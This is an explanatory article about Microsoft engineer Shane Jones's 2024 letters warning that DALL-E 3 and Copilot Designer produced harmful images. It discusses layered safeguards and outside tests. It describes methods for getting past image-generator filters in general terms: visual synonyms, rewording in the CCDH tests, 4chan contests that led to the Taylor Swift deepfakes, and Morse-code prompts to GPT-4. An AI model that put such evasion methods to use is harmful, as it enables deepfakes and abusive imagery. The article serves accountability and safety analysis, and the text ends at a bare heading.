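# Shane Jones's January 2024 letter to Washington State officials about DALL-E 3

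## The image generator and the events before the letter

On January 30, 2024, Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, wrote to four officials from Washington State, where Microsoft has its headquarters: Senators Patty Murray and Maria Cantwell, Representative Adam Smith and Attorney General Bob Ferguson. He said that DALL-E 3, an image generator from the AI company OpenAI, was a public safety risk and should be removed from public use until OpenAI had addressed the problems. He also said that Microsoft had made him delete an earlier public letter about it.

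The technology news site GeekWire obtained the letter and reported on it the same day. That March, Jones attached the full text to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his letter to a committee of Microsoft's board. Much of the dispute that followed was about what it means to get past one safeguard in a system that has several.

### How DALL-E 3 makes an image

DALL-E 3 generates a new image from a written description, called a prompt. OpenAI trained it on pictures paired with captions, so that it learned which visual features go with which words. It is a diffusion model, which means it starts from random noise and removes the noise in small steps, using the prompt to guide each step toward a matching picture.

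OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the model's risks, tests and safeguards, describes how ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, handled image requests. GPT-4, the language model behind ChatGPT at the time, talked with the user and then wrote the prompt that DALL-E 3 received. If the request was vague, GPT-4 added details to make the picture more interesting. OpenAI used this step for safety as well as image quality.

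### The safeguards, from training to finished image

One of the six safeguards OpenAI described acts before anyone types a request. The company filtered graphic sexual and violent content, and some hate symbols, out of the training images. A model trained on few images of something should be worse at drawing it. But compared with DALL-E 2, the previous version, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent imagery and put narrower ones on categories such as graphic sexualization. It did so because women appeared disproportionately often in the images that strict filters removed, which biased the model against generating women. The looser filters reduced that bias and left more training data. Presumably they also let in more borderline material, which matters because Jones would argue that the trouble began with how OpenAI trained the model.

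The other five act on a request as it comes in. ChatGPT can refuse to write an image prompt on a sensitive topic. Classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, screen the messages between the user and ChatGPT and trigger a refusal if a message seems to break OpenAI's rules. Blocklists catch particular words and names. OpenAI compiled them from its experience with DALL-E 2, its own search for risks and early users' results.

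When GPT-4 turns a request into a prompt, it also removes the names of public figures and describes branded objects generically. In one of OpenAI's examples, it replaced LeBron James's name with "a professional basketball player" in a request to show him as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby.

The last safeguard is a classifier that scores the output image, which the system can block before the user sees it. OpenAI added a second attempt for sexually suggestive images. If the classifier detects one, the system sends the prompt back to DALL-E 3 with a flag set, and the classifier then steers the noise-removal process away from the content that triggered it.

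DALL-E 3 has several layers of safeguards because OpenAI's testers found that early versions were vulnerable to what the company called visual synonyms, harmless words that produce a prohibited image. A user who cannot ask for blood can ask for "red liquid". A check on the text is unlikely to catch this, but a check on the finished image might. Getting past one safeguard therefore does not necessarily defeat the whole system, and a claim to have found a bypass is incomplete unless it specifies which safeguard failed and what the system produced.

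One of OpenAI's tests gives an idea of how the layers divided the work. The company took 500 prompts from its early trial that it had found likely to produce public figures, and ran them through the launch version:

| What happened | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT refused | 33.8% |
| The image component refused (for instance, the output classifier) | 29.0% |
| An image of a public figure came out | about 0.7% |
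| An image without a public figure came out | the remainder, about 36.5% |

ChatGPT accounted for more than half of the refusals. The later layers might have caught some of the same prompts if ChatGPT had let them through, but the system card has no figures for a run without ChatGPT.

### Why ChatGPT and Copilot Designer could differ

That gap matters because Microsoft's image generator did not run inside ChatGPT. Three of the six safeguards (the refusals, the message screening and the rewriting) belong, as OpenAI described them, to the conversation with ChatGPT and not to the image model. OpenAI's outside testers had used DALL-E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the API, which lets other software call the model, and the company acknowledged in the same document that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results.

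Microsoft put its own safeguards around the model. In its October 2023 launch announcement, *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, the company promised an invisible watermark and a content moderation system. The watermark records that an image was made by AI and when, which helps people identify the image afterwards but does not prevent its creation. The moderation system was meant to remove harmful images, including those with nudity, violence, hate speech or illegal activities. Microsoft described this system in two sentences and did not list its parts, so readers cannot use the announcement to compare it layer by layer with OpenAI's.

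Jones distinguished between OpenAI's model and the products built on it. In *Microsoft engineer sounds alarm on AI image-generator to US officials*, a March 2024 report for the Associated Press, O'Brien quoted him as placing the "core issue" in the model while saying that ChatGPT users would not get the same harmful outputs. Jones said ChatGPT's own safeguards already dealt with many of the problems he saw in Microsoft's product. That is one engineer's judgment, but it fits OpenAI's account of how the system works. It also means that a result from either product does not show what the other would do.

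### A product with many names

Microsoft renamed the generator often enough to make the coverage confusing. It launched the tool as Bing Image Creator in March 2023, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft engineer flags Copilot Designer concerns* (2024). In January 2024, Neowin's *Microsoft makes another name change* reported that an announcement about something else had used a new name, "Image Creator from Designer". On January 23, a week before Jones's letter, Microsoft added a note to its *Art and creative writing Copilot AI showcase* (2023) saying that Bing Image Creator "is now Designer". By March, Jones and the press were calling it Copilot Designer, the least ambiguous of the names.

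The name is ambiguous because Microsoft already had a separate app called Microsoft Designer, for making things like invitations and websites. Neowin reported that the app had been in public preview since April 2023 and had used DALL-E 3 since November. When Jones wrote "Microsoft Designer" in January 2024, and when journalists wrote "Designer" that same week, they could have meant either product. Both used OpenAI's model, so the point about shared weaknesses holds either way, but it is less certain that their filters were identical.

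DALL-E 3 has since largely disappeared. OpenAI introduced its successor, image generation built into the GPT-4o model, in March 2025. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company notified developers on November 14, 2025 and removed DALL-E 3 from its API on May 12, 2026. Microsoft disabled the model earlier on Azure, its cloud service, according to a March 12 post on the company's help forum by a customer seeking alternatives (HerrB92, 2026, *Azure OpenAI/Foundry*). OpenAI also scheduled the end of the dedicated DALL-E tool in ChatGPT for August 30, 2026, though Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* noted that newer models had already replaced the technology behind it.

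Microsoft's consumer generator, once again called Bing Image Creator, kept DALL-E 3 the longest. Microsoft made one of its own models the default there in July 2026, according to its *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash*, but in late August its *Frequently asked questions* still listed DALL-E 3 as one of three models a user could pick. Anyone who tried to repeat Jones's tests there would be testing the safeguards of 2026, so failing to reproduce his images would be weak evidence about what he saw in 2023.

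### Jones and the two companies

By late 2023, Microsoft had invested around $13 billion in OpenAI, according to Capital Brief. It also had a nonvoting observer's seat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. OpenAI thanked Microsoft's Azure team for the infrastructure on which it trained DALL-E 3, and the Bing and safety teams for their work on safe deployment. OpenAI also used a Microsoft image-analysis service to clean up the data for its own classifier of suggestive images.

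In December 2023, Jones appealed to OpenAI's board in a LinkedIn post that he later deleted. He asked the board to withdraw a model that his own employer, Microsoft, was selling products built on. He addressed the post to three board members by name and to Microsoft, which was an observer on the board.

Jones's job did not include testing DALL-E 3. O'Brien said he worked on AI products for Microsoft's retail customers. The Decoder (2024) reported that he had no part in developing the image generator and probed it in his spare time. Jones called this "personal red teaming", after the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm. Microsoft has its own red teams, and the company told reporters that Jones did not belong to any of them, according to Axios' *Whistleblowers call out AI's flaws*.

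Microsoft is right that Jones was outside the team, but this does little to discredit his report. Outsiders can find real flaws, and professional software testers routinely rely on their reports. His position matters more for his explanations than for his observations. He could see what the model produced from his prompts, but he had to rely more on inference about the causes. In the January letter, he based his conclusion partly on "my understanding of how the model was trained".

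### The Taylor Swift images

On January 24, 2024, six days before Jones wrote to the officials, sexually explicit AI images of the singer Taylor Swift flooded X, formerly Twitter. This was the kind of abuse Jones had in mind, and it became national news. One post drew more than 45 million views and stayed up for about 17 hours, according to a report by The Verge quoted in *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning*, an article in the technology newsletter Platformer.

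Emanuel Maiberg and Samantha Cole of the news site 404 Media traced the pictures to a Telegram group that traded abusive images of women. Someone had posted exactly the same images there a day before they flooded X. The group's tools included a free Microsoft image generator. 404 Media's follow-up, *Microsoft Closes Loophole That Created AI Porn of Taylor Swift*, also named the anonymous forum 4chan as a source and reported that Microsoft had added protections to Designer after the site's first story.

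Microsoft did not accept that its tool had made the images. A spokesperson told GeekWire that it was "currently unclear where these images originated", and that the company had strengthened its safety systems "out of extreme caution". NewsNation's *Deepfake explicit images of Taylor Swift spread on social media* reported that one group of researchers was 90 percent confident that diffusion models had produced the images, but had not tried to find out which one. OpenAI said in the same story that it declined requests naming Swift.

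The best evidence on method came after Jones had sent his letter. In February, Bloomberg's *Taylor Swift Deepfakes Originated From AI Challenge, Report Says* covered research by Graphika, a company that analyzes social networks. Graphika found that 4chan users had held daily competitions for weeks to find words that would get past the filters of popular image generators, including Microsoft Designer and DALL-E. This is the visual-synonym problem again, exploited by a group. Platformer reported that Microsoft had blocked the relevant keywords within hours, but that fix looks fragile because the competitors had been practicing ways around keyword blocks.

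There is good evidence that people in the group behind the images used a Microsoft generator, and that users were looking for gaps in its filters. No published test ties the pictures of Swift to DALL-E 3, and nothing connects the technique Jones had reported in December with the ones the 4chan users found. Jones worded his claim fairly carefully, writing that the group had "allegedly" created the images and offering the episode as an example of the abuse he feared.

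Politicians and executives had to respond within days. On Friday, January 26, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, called the spread of the images "alarming". Sink (2024) reported in *White House deplores ‘alarming’ sexually-explicit AI-generated images of Taylor Swift* that she wanted social networks to enforce their own rules and that the White House wanted Congress to consider legislation. She criticized the platforms that spread the pictures more than the companies whose software could make them.

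The NBC anchor Lester Holt asked Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, about the images and Microsoft's responsibility. Nadella called the situation "alarming and terrible" and said "we have to act". He also described guardrails around the technology as "our responsibility", although GeekWire found it unclear whether he was referring to Microsoft's part in this case or to deepfakes in general. NBC scheduled the interview for the evening of Tuesday, January 30, and Jones sent his letter that morning.

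## What the letter says and how Microsoft answered it

Almost everything known about the two months before January 30 comes from Jones. He gave his account in the January letter, in a statement to GeekWire that evening, and in March in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*. The versions are consistent, but because all three are his, it helps to see which steps anyone else has confirmed.

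| Date | What happened | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|
| December 1, 2023 | Jones reported a bypass to his managers and to Report It Now, Microsoft's internal system for security incidents. Staff closed the case the same day. | Jones, who quoted the reply. Microsoft confirmed that it had pointed him to OpenAI. |
| December 9 | Jones sent the details through OpenAI's website. | Jones. OpenAI confirmed receiving a report but gave no date. |
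| December 14 | Jones posted the LinkedIn letter in the morning and told his managers. Soon afterwards his manager passed on a demand to delete it, and he did. | Jones only |
| Mid-December to January | Jones asked repeatedly for the reason and got no answer from the lawyers. | Jones only |
| January 30, 2024 | Jones wrote to the four officials. | The letter itself. Both companies responded through the press. |

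According to the text Jones gave GeekWire, Report It Now replied in December that its team watched Microsoft's corporate network and user accounts for cybersecurity threats, and that his report did not seem to affect either. It told him he should "submit feedback over Open AI website". Microsoft's security staff apparently turned the report away because of its subject, without testing it. That is understandable, since nobody had broken into Microsoft's network, but it left no one at Microsoft clearly responsible for a possible flaw in a model the company used in its own products.

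Jones says he heard nothing from OpenAI after December 9, and he went public five days later. Security researchers commonly give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish the details, so this was quick. But Jones announced only that a vulnerability existed, without explaining how to exploit it.

### What Jones asked of OpenAI's board

Jones wrote the LinkedIn letter as a private individual and stated that he did not speak for Microsoft. He told the board that two weeks earlier he had found a way to bypass "some of the content filtering safeguards" and make disturbing, violent images, and that OpenAI had still not fixed the flaw.

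Jones urged OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3 immediately, both in the company's own products and in the API. He wanted OpenAI to then review every stage of the model's development and deployment, starting by finding and removing harmful content in the training data. He thought the company would probably have to retrain the model before releasing it again.

Jones called for retraining because, he argued, adding filters to a dangerous model after training is not enough, especially if nobody has tested them rigorously and they "rely on AI to monitor AI". The reasoning is roughly that a model that has learned to draw something can still draw it after its developer adds filters. The filters have to catch every harmful request or picture, and a user can keep trying until one gets through. Many of the filters are also AI models, which make errors of their own. If the image model had never learned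 to draw the harmful content, a user who got past the filters would gain much less.

This is a good argument for starting with the training data, but it does not show that cleaner data would be enough. OpenAI had already filtered its training images and found that stricter filters introduced bias. An image model also combines things it learned separately. One trained on pictures of teenagers and pictures of rifles can probably draw a teenager with a rifle, even if no training picture showed the two together. Jones also gave the board no evidence that OpenAI had tested its filters badly. In February he told colleagues that Copilot Designer did "a pretty good job" of detecting widespread gun violence and blood, so he did not think filters were useless.

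The harm Jones described in December was mostly psychological. He was worried about the mental health of children and of people affected by mass shootings, domestic violence and hate crimes. He did not mention deepfakes, sexual images or pictures of real people.

### The claims in the January letter

By January 30, Jones was writing about Microsoft as well as OpenAI. He made three claims to the officials, each needing different evidence: DALL-E 3 was dangerous, Microsoft knew it was, and Microsoft had tried to silence him.

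Jones based his claim that DALL-E 3 was dangerous on his own research, but he gave the officials no images, prompts or description of the technique. They could ask him for more, but could not check the claim from the letter alone.

Jones wrote that Microsoft "was aware of these vulnerabilities and the potential for abuse". In its statement, Microsoft acknowledged his report but said it had investigated and found that his technique did not get past its filters. If Microsoft was right, his report had not made it aware of a working bypass.

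In March, Jones made a wider version of this claim, for which he had better evidence. He pointed out that OpenAI had acknowledged in its October 2023 system card that harmless prompts sometimes produced suggestive pictures, particularly of women. The passage shows that OpenAI knew of the tendency and that Microsoft could have read about it. But it described an early version of the model, so Jones needed his own images to argue that the released product still had the problem.

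Jones did not write that anyone had used the vulnerability he found to make the Taylor Swift images. The looser connection he drew is also weaker than it sounds, because his public LinkedIn letter was about violent images and mental health. He may have raised sexual images with his managers in December, but the letter does not mention them. The episode supports only his general point that people will look for ways around the guardrails.

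### What he wanted the officials to do

Jones asked the four officials to look into the risks of DALL-E 3 and other image generators, and into the governance and responsible AI practices of the companies that build and market them. He thought OpenAI should withdraw DALL-E 3, but he did not ask the officials to take it off the market. He also wanted the government to create a way to report and track specific AI risks, and to reassure workers at AI companies that they could raise concerns without retaliation. He accepted that legislation would take time, but argued that companies should already be accountable for the safety of their products and disclose the risks they know about.

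The reporting system is the most practical of these ideas, and it reflects Jones's own experience. He had reported the same problem to his managers, a security desk and OpenAI, and had no way to find out what any of them had done about it. An outside body could at least record when a report arrived and who had to answer it. Someone would still have to test whether the report was correct, and Jones did not say which agency should do that or what powers it would need.

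Jones described an order to delete a post, followed by a long silence. He did not claim that Microsoft had dismissed, demoted or threatened him, but he wrote that employees like him "should not be intimidated into staying silent". When GeekWire asked whether he considered himself a whistleblower and would seek legal protection as one if necessary, he said yes. Whether the law would protect him depends on what he reported and to whom.

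### The deleted post

According to Jones, his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department had demanded he delete the LinkedIn letter. The manager said the lawyers would email their justification very soon, but that Jones must not wait for it. Jones "reluctantly" deleted the letter. He says the email never came, although he asked for an explanation repeatedly over the following month and offered to help fix the vulnerability. In March he wrote that the department, Corporate, External and Legal Affairs (CELA), was still refusing to communicate with him directly.

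Jones learned what the lawyers wanted only through his manager, who may have passed on an order exactly or made a request sound firmer than it was. Jones wrote that the lawyers had "demanded" the deletion, but he also called it a "takedown request". He did not attach any message from CELA or his manager to his letters.

Microsoft did not confirm, deny or explain the demand in any statement the press quoted. GeekWire published the company's original answer and an expanded version in January. In March Microsoft gave similar statements to the Associated Press, quoted in O'Brien's *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (2024), and to Bloomberg, whose story NDTV also ran as *Microsoft Worker Says AI Tool Tends To Create "Sexually Objectified" Images* (2024). In both, Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and appreciated their testing, but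 it did not mention the post.

This silence is only weak evidence, since companies often refuse to discuss their dealings with individual employees. Still, Microsoft disputed Jones's technique on the day of the letter without disputing anything he said about the deletion, which he had just described in writing to two senators and a state attorney general. It seems likely that his manager told him to take the post down and presented this as the lawyers' decision.

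The reason is much less clear. Jones suspected that the company wanted to prevent negative press coverage. The lawyers might also have objected to an employee announcing an unfixed flaw in a partner's product, or worried about Microsoft's observer seat on the board he was addressing. Microsoft has not publicly given either explanation.

Jones called this "Microsoft's efforts to silence me", a broader claim than the removal of one post. The details he gave support the narrower claim. CNN reported that he posted his letter to the Federal Trade Commission on LinkedIn in March, and its report did not mention a second demand to delete. By then the first demand had been in the news for five weeks, and another would have looked bad for Microsoft.

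### Microsoft's answer about reporting channels

Microsoft told GeekWire that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended them to Jones so that it could validate and test his concerns before he made them public. The closed case is good evidence that he had already used these channels, though Microsoft's statement alone suggests otherwise. About two weeks before the LinkedIn letter, he used the system his managers had pointed him to and was told to try OpenAI.

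Microsoft then expanded its statement, saying it had encouraged Jones to use OpenAI's standard reporting channels because his report concerned an OpenAI product. It added that one of Microsoft's senior product leaders had shared his feedback with OpenAI, which investigated right away. This supports Jones's account of where Microsoft sent him. It also seems inconsistent with the original statement, because sending a report to OpenAI is different from validating it through Microsoft's own channels. Microsoft may have meant some other channel, or advice it gave later. It named no channel and gave no dates, so it is hard to tell whether the two statements conflict.

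The missing date for the product leader's message matters more. If the leader sent it to OpenAI before December 14, someone senior had taken Jones's report seriously while he believed nobody was listening. If the leader sent it after the LinkedIn letter, or after the Swift images had become news, it would support Jones's view that the ordinary reporting route had failed. It is also unclear whether "feedback" meant the technical report or the letter to the board.

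Microsoft added that it was "connecting with this colleague" about any remaining concerns. Jones replied that, as of 5 p.m. that day, nobody from the company had contacted him to discuss them. Some contact followed. *Shane Jones*, an undated case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers, cites a Microsoft spokesperson as saying the company had arranged for Jones to meet employees who worked on responsible AI.

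### Reporting and CELA in the letter to Microsoft's board

Jones gave a fuller account of internal reporting in *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*. He thought Microsoft handled cybersecurity reports very well and had expected the same for AI, but he found that its Office of Responsible AI took reports through an email alias that reached five employees. People who wrote to the alias got no tracking number or promised response time, and it did not appear to him that anyone monitored it around the clock. He also wrote that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the people who ran it.

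That last point is the most serious if it is right. Five people can handle a lot of email, but engineers cannot fix problems they aren't told about. But the claim rests on Jones's recollection of one conversation, and he wrote only that Microsoft had no tracking system "that I am aware of". Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter* reported his allegation that the product team received more than 1,000 complaints a day through product feedback, and that he had been told it lacked the resources to investigate them all.

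On February 14, Jones called for Copilot Designer's temporary removal in a post on an internal Microsoft channel called Senior Leader Connection. The post drew more than 70,000 views. By March he had also met the senior managers responsible for the product. But he still had no process that required someone to give him a decision and the reasons for it.

Jones asked the board committee for an independent review of how Microsoft handles reports about AI and an independent investigation into why managers kept marketing products with known risks. He also asked for an investigation into whether CELA, Microsoft's legal department, had interfered with OpenAI's board. Under its charter, OpenAI owes its "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, while Microsoft had a commercial interest in keeping DALL-E 3 available. Jones argued that it was serious for Microsoft's lawyers to stop an employee from taking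 a safety concern to the directors responsible for upholding that charter.

The conflict of interest is real, but interference would be hard to establish. The post was public for a while before Jones deleted it, and the directors may have seen it or received it from Microsoft. Jones said he was told to delete the post, but he did not say he was barred from writing to the board privately. In March he wrote that he still did not know whether Microsoft had delivered the letter, and this is not clear from the companies' published statements. According to AIWI, there is also no public information on whether the committee acted on his requests.

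### Jones's position since then

AIWI's case study describes Jones as still working at Microsoft as a principal software engineering manager and still testing AI products in his spare time. It mentions no dismissal or demotion, which is some evidence against open retaliation. But AIWI worked from public information and could easily have missed something less visible, such as a lost promotion.

Jones's relations with OpenAI seem to have improved. He confirmed that the company had met with him to discuss his concerns. OpenAI later publicly thanked him for finding that GPT-4 let users generate DALL-E 3 images from Morse code prompts that it would have refused in English.

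## What tests showed about the images and the safeguards

Jones and the two companies disagreed most directly about the technique he reported in December 2023. He told the officials that it got past "some of the guardrails" on DALL-E 3. Microsoft denied that the technique had bypassed the filters in any of its image generators, and OpenAI told GeekWire that it "does not bypass our safety systems".

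Jones does not appear to have published the technique, and neither company appears to have published its tests. His caution was reasonable while he believed the flaw had not been fixed, but it means outsiders cannot test the technique themselves. They also cannot tell which prompts the companies tried, in which products, how many times, or what would have counted as a failure.

### How both sides could be right

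Jones was writing about some of the guardrails, while the companies were responding about their systems as a whole. A system with several guardrails can miss far fewer harmful requests than any one of them would alone. For illustration, suppose a check on the prompt and a check on the finished image each miss one harmful case in ten. If their errors are independent, a harmful request gets past both one time in a hundred.

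If a tester finds a kind of prompt that the first check never catches, one in ten of his requests will produce a harmful picture, ten times as many as before, while the system still stops the rest. He can truthfully say that he got past a guardrail. But a company that tries the same technique five times has about a 59 percent chance of seeing every attempt fail, and may honestly conclude that it doesn't work.

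The same thing happens without any trick when a harmless prompt leads the model to draw something harmful. The prompt check doesn't block the prompt, so only the image check can stop the picture, and it misses one in ten of them.

OpenAI first trained its classifier for sexually suggestive images on labels from a text-moderation tool, which were based on the prompts rather than the images. The classifier could easily miss the same content as the text tool, so their errors may well not be independent. OpenAI found that many of the labels were wrong, because a prompt that looked unsafe could still produce a safe image, and cleaned up the data.

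Layered safeguards do not fully explain the conflicting accounts. In the LinkedIn letter, Jones said the vulnerability let him "create disturbing, violent images", so on his account some pictures got through every check. Those pictures may have disturbed him without breaking the companies' rules. OpenAI may also have fixed the vulnerability after December 14, when Jones said it still existed, and before January 30, when the company used the present tense. But OpenAI did not say that it had fixed anything, and Microsoft's denial was in the past tense, which a later fix would not explain.

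### What OpenAI had measured before launch

The suggestive images that OpenAI acknowledged in its system card, especially those of women, came from harmless prompts and required no bypass of the safeguards. One prompt described a person enjoying a picnic in a park, with snacks on a checkered blanket.

OpenAI reported several measurements of its fixes. In the table, "before" means the early model in the first two rows and the first version of the image classifier in the other three.

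| What OpenAI measured | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts, chosen to provoke the problem, that gave suggestive images | no figure | 0.7% |
| Images showing public figures, from 500 artificial prompts asking for them | 2.5% | 0% |
| Suggestive images from the early trial that the classifier caught | 73.5% | 93.9% |
| Hard cases the classifier caught, out of 64 images | 1.6% | 78.1% |
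| Acceptable images the classifier wrongly flagged | 22.3% | 10.4% |

Only the first row bears on Jones's complaint, and it is also the weakest evidence. OpenAI wrote that the rate had "dropped" to 0.7% but did not give the earlier rate, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It did not say how many prompts it used. It said its evaluations relied on output classifiers, so a picture that fooled the classifiers might also have gone uncounted.

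The 64 hard cases were mostly pictures with only a small offensive area. The first classifier caught one of them and the final one caught 50, missing 14. Together these figures support OpenAI's claim that it found the problem and worked on it seriously. They don't show that the problem was gone, and they describe OpenAI's system, not Microsoft's.

### What Jones found in Copilot Designer

By February 2024, Jones was focusing on images the product made without anyone bypassing its safeguards. In his internal post of February 14, which he attached to *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns*, he reported that the prompt "car accident" alone had produced an image of a woman kneeling in front of a car in only her underwear. Other images from the same prompt showed women in lingerie sitting on the hood or walking in front of the car. He wrote that the prompt "pro choice" "routinely" produced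 insensitive or alarming images.

These failures differ from the bypass he reported in December, which requires a user to deliberately work around the safeguards to get a prohibited image. Someone who types "car accident" wants a picture of a car accident, and might be a child doing a school project. Blocking malicious users would not protect that person. The developer has to change what the model generates or filter the image after it is generated.

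Jones also reported that Copilot Designer would draw teenagers with realistic assault rifles when he asked for them. These images matched his prompts, so the complaint is about what Microsoft allowed the tool to draw. He had found the tool fairly good at catching widespread gun violence and blood, which suggests that its filters targeted gore more than young people holding weapons.

In March, Jones sent the committee of Microsoft's board a link to an archive of more than 200 images from Copilot Designer that concerned him. The archive can show that the product made such pictures, and it gives Microsoft's engineers examples to work from. But it can't show how often the product made them, because Jones selected the images and did not say how many he generated in all. Two hundred images would be one in five of a hypothetical 1,000, but one in 500 of a hypothetical 100,000. Jones wrote only that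 the tool had a "tendency" to add a sexualized woman to "some of the pictures".

To measure how often a model produces a certain kind of image, a tester has to fix the prompts in advance and count every result. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) describes such a prompt set for measuring sexualized images. The set combines gender and race with 20 everyday objects and settings, in prompts for images such as a woman holding a suitcase or a man next to a sheep. Jones could have run a similar test on Copilot Designer, though Microsoft was much better placed to do it.

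### What reporters found with the same product

GZERO Media reported that the business news channel CNBC had replicated some of Jones's results, including the sexualized women, the teenagers with rifles, and the demons and monsters that appeared alongside terms related to abortion rights. The replication matters more than the size of the archive because it makes it unlikely that Jones had collected a few freak results or misdescribed them.

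Avram Piltch, an editor at the technology site Tom's Hardware, ran an informal test on the day of the March letters. He entered "Jewish boss" several times and got a series of antisemitic stereotypes, including men playing with money. He reported this in an opinion piece, *Microsoft engineer begs FTC to stop Copilot's offensive image generator*, without saying how many images he got. But his prompt was neutral, so he had independently found the same kind of failure that Jones described.

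CNBC asked for an "automobile accident" and received images of women in revealing, lacy clothing on top of wrecked cars. Sean Endicott tried a similar request for Windows Central's *Microsoft censors Copilot following employee whistleblowing*, but saw no such women in any of his pictures. The two results are compatible because an image generator gives different pictures each time. For the same reason, a handful of images shows little about how often it produces such content.

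Academic researchers have studied harmless prompts more systematically, but on other models. *ART* (2024) used an automated search for prompts that safety detectors rated as harmless but that produced harmful pictures. The search succeeded between 56 and 63 percent of the time on three popular open-source image models, which is good evidence that the problem is not unique to DALL-E 3. Ordinary users would see a much lower rate because they are not searching for failures, and these figures cannot be used as a rate for Copilot Designer.

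### Comparing Microsoft's product with OpenAI's

Jones told O'Brien that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of these problems. If he was right, the same model should have behaved worse in Microsoft's product than in ChatGPT. Three outside tests provide evidence on whether it did.

The earliest test came in the first days after Microsoft adopted DALL-E 3. *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023), by the investigative journalism group Bellingcat, found that users could easily get around the filters of Bing Image Creator. The tool refused some prompts outright, apparently based on a list of keywords, and blocked other pictures after it had begun to generate them. It included explicit Nazi symbols more consistently than any of the three competing image generators Bellingcat tested. It also followed complicated prompts better, so part of the danger came from the model's skill. OpenAI responded that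 Microsoft "implements their own safety mitigations" for DALL-E 3. Bellingcat gave no rates and did not test ChatGPT.

A second test, from the month in which Jones reported the vulnerability he had found, compared Microsoft's safeguards with OpenAI's. An artist, Josh McDuffie, had written a prompt that made Microsoft's tool produce violent images of politicians and members of ethnic minorities. OpenAI's defenses blocked the same prompt, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft Bing Image Creator generates images of politicians' mangled heads*, a summary of a Washington Post column by Geoffrey Fowler. McDuffie and Fowler both submitted the prompt to Microsoft's program that rewards people for finding flaws. Microsoft rejected both reports, saying this was not the kind of security vulnerability it fixed, though a spokesman later conceded that the company could have done more.

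This was only one prompt, and a summary of a newspaper column is not the best source for it. Still, it undercuts any suggestion that Microsoft's filters were generally sound that winter, and it shows that Microsoft could receive a working bypass and not class it as a vulnerability. It does not refute what Microsoft said about Jones's prompt, because McDuffie's may have been quite different.

The best numbers come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. CCDH (2024) tried 40 prompts about the US presidential election on each of four image generators, 160 tests in all. Half the prompts asked for compromising pictures of Donald Trump or Joe Biden, and half for false evidence of fraud or intimidation at the polls. The researchers first made each request plainly, then reworded it to try to get around the safeguards. They counted a test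 as a safeguard failure if either attempt produced a realistic and misleading image.

| Product | All 40 prompts | 20 voting prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Image Creator (Microsoft) | 38% | 75% |
| ChatGPT Plus (OpenAI) | 28% | 55% |
| DreamStudio | 35% | 40% |
| Midjourney | 65% | 65% |

Both DALL-E 3 products blocked every prompt about candidates, so all their failures involved voting. Microsoft's product failed on 15 prompts and OpenAI's ChatGPT Plus on 11, a difference that could easily be chance. The results for plain requests are more informative. ChatGPT Plus was the only one of the four products that produced no realistic images from them, so all 11 of its failures came after rewording. This fits Jones's view that ChatGPT had an extra layer that mattered, but it also shows that rewording could get past that layer.

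CCDH tested for election disinformation, and its rates would not apply to violent or sexual images. The rates also depend on both how well the safeguards worked and how convincing the images were. DreamStudio rarely refused anything, but it did better than Image Creator partly because errors made its images unconvincing.

### Whether the images were harmful enough to matter

Axios objected that some of Jones's examples seemed less dangerous than others, and that many were the kind of image anyone could find on social media or through a search engine. One prompt, which asked for a teenage party and included a slang term for cannabis, had produced pictures of underage drinking and drug use.

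The objection is persuasive for that example. The prompt is practically a request for drugs, and a picture of teenagers drinking adds little to what is already online. The objection is weaker for "car accident", because people who find sexualized pictures through a search have usually looked for them, while that prompt doesn't request one. Jones also told the Federal Trade Commission that Microsoft rated its Android app "E for Everyone" and had refused his suggestion to change this to "Mature 17+". An image can be too mild to count as a public safety risk and still be wrong for an app rated suitable for everyone. Much of the March evidence supports a complaint about labeling and product quality better than it supports the January letter's call to withdraw DALL-E 3.

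### What changed after the letters

By March 8, two days after Jones's letters became public, Microsoft had blocked the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Copilot also refused to draw children or teenagers playing assassins with assault rifles, and it warned users that they could lose access after repeated violations. Stuff (2024), a South African technology site, tried the three prompts and got a refusal that cited Microsoft's responsible AI guidelines.

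Publicity probably did more than routine monitoring to prompt the blocks. They appeared within days of the press coverage, though Jones had described the "pro choice" and rifle images to colleagues three weeks earlier. Microsoft said only that it was continuously monitoring and adjusting its controls.

Blocking a phrase also stops harmless uses along with harmful ones, and it leaves the model unchanged. When Endicott asked Copilot for a picture of "a pro choice person", the refusal message included a notice that the tool sometimes blocked safe content by mistake. Microsoft could hardly block every ordinary phrase that might produce a harmful image, and Windows Central reported that CNBC could still get images of car crashes with pools of blood and mutilated faces. The Decoder reported that the tool still produced Disney characters too.

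A stricter check on finished images would catch more of these cases, but Microsoft had already run into a drawback. After the company tightened its restrictions earlier, Image Creator would generate a picture and then immediately censor it. TechRadar's *Microsoft reins in Bing AI's Image Creator* reported that this happened about a third of the time when another site tried to reproduce the problem.

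In its January statement, OpenAI listed safeguards on ChatGPT and the API but did not connect any of them to Jones's report. When the company later thanked him for a separate finding about GPT-4, Jones replied, according to AIWI, that OpenAI valued independent researchers and had accepted his feedback. That finding makes it more plausible that he could identify real weaknesses in layered safeguards, but it is not evidence that the December technique worked.

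## How the officials responded

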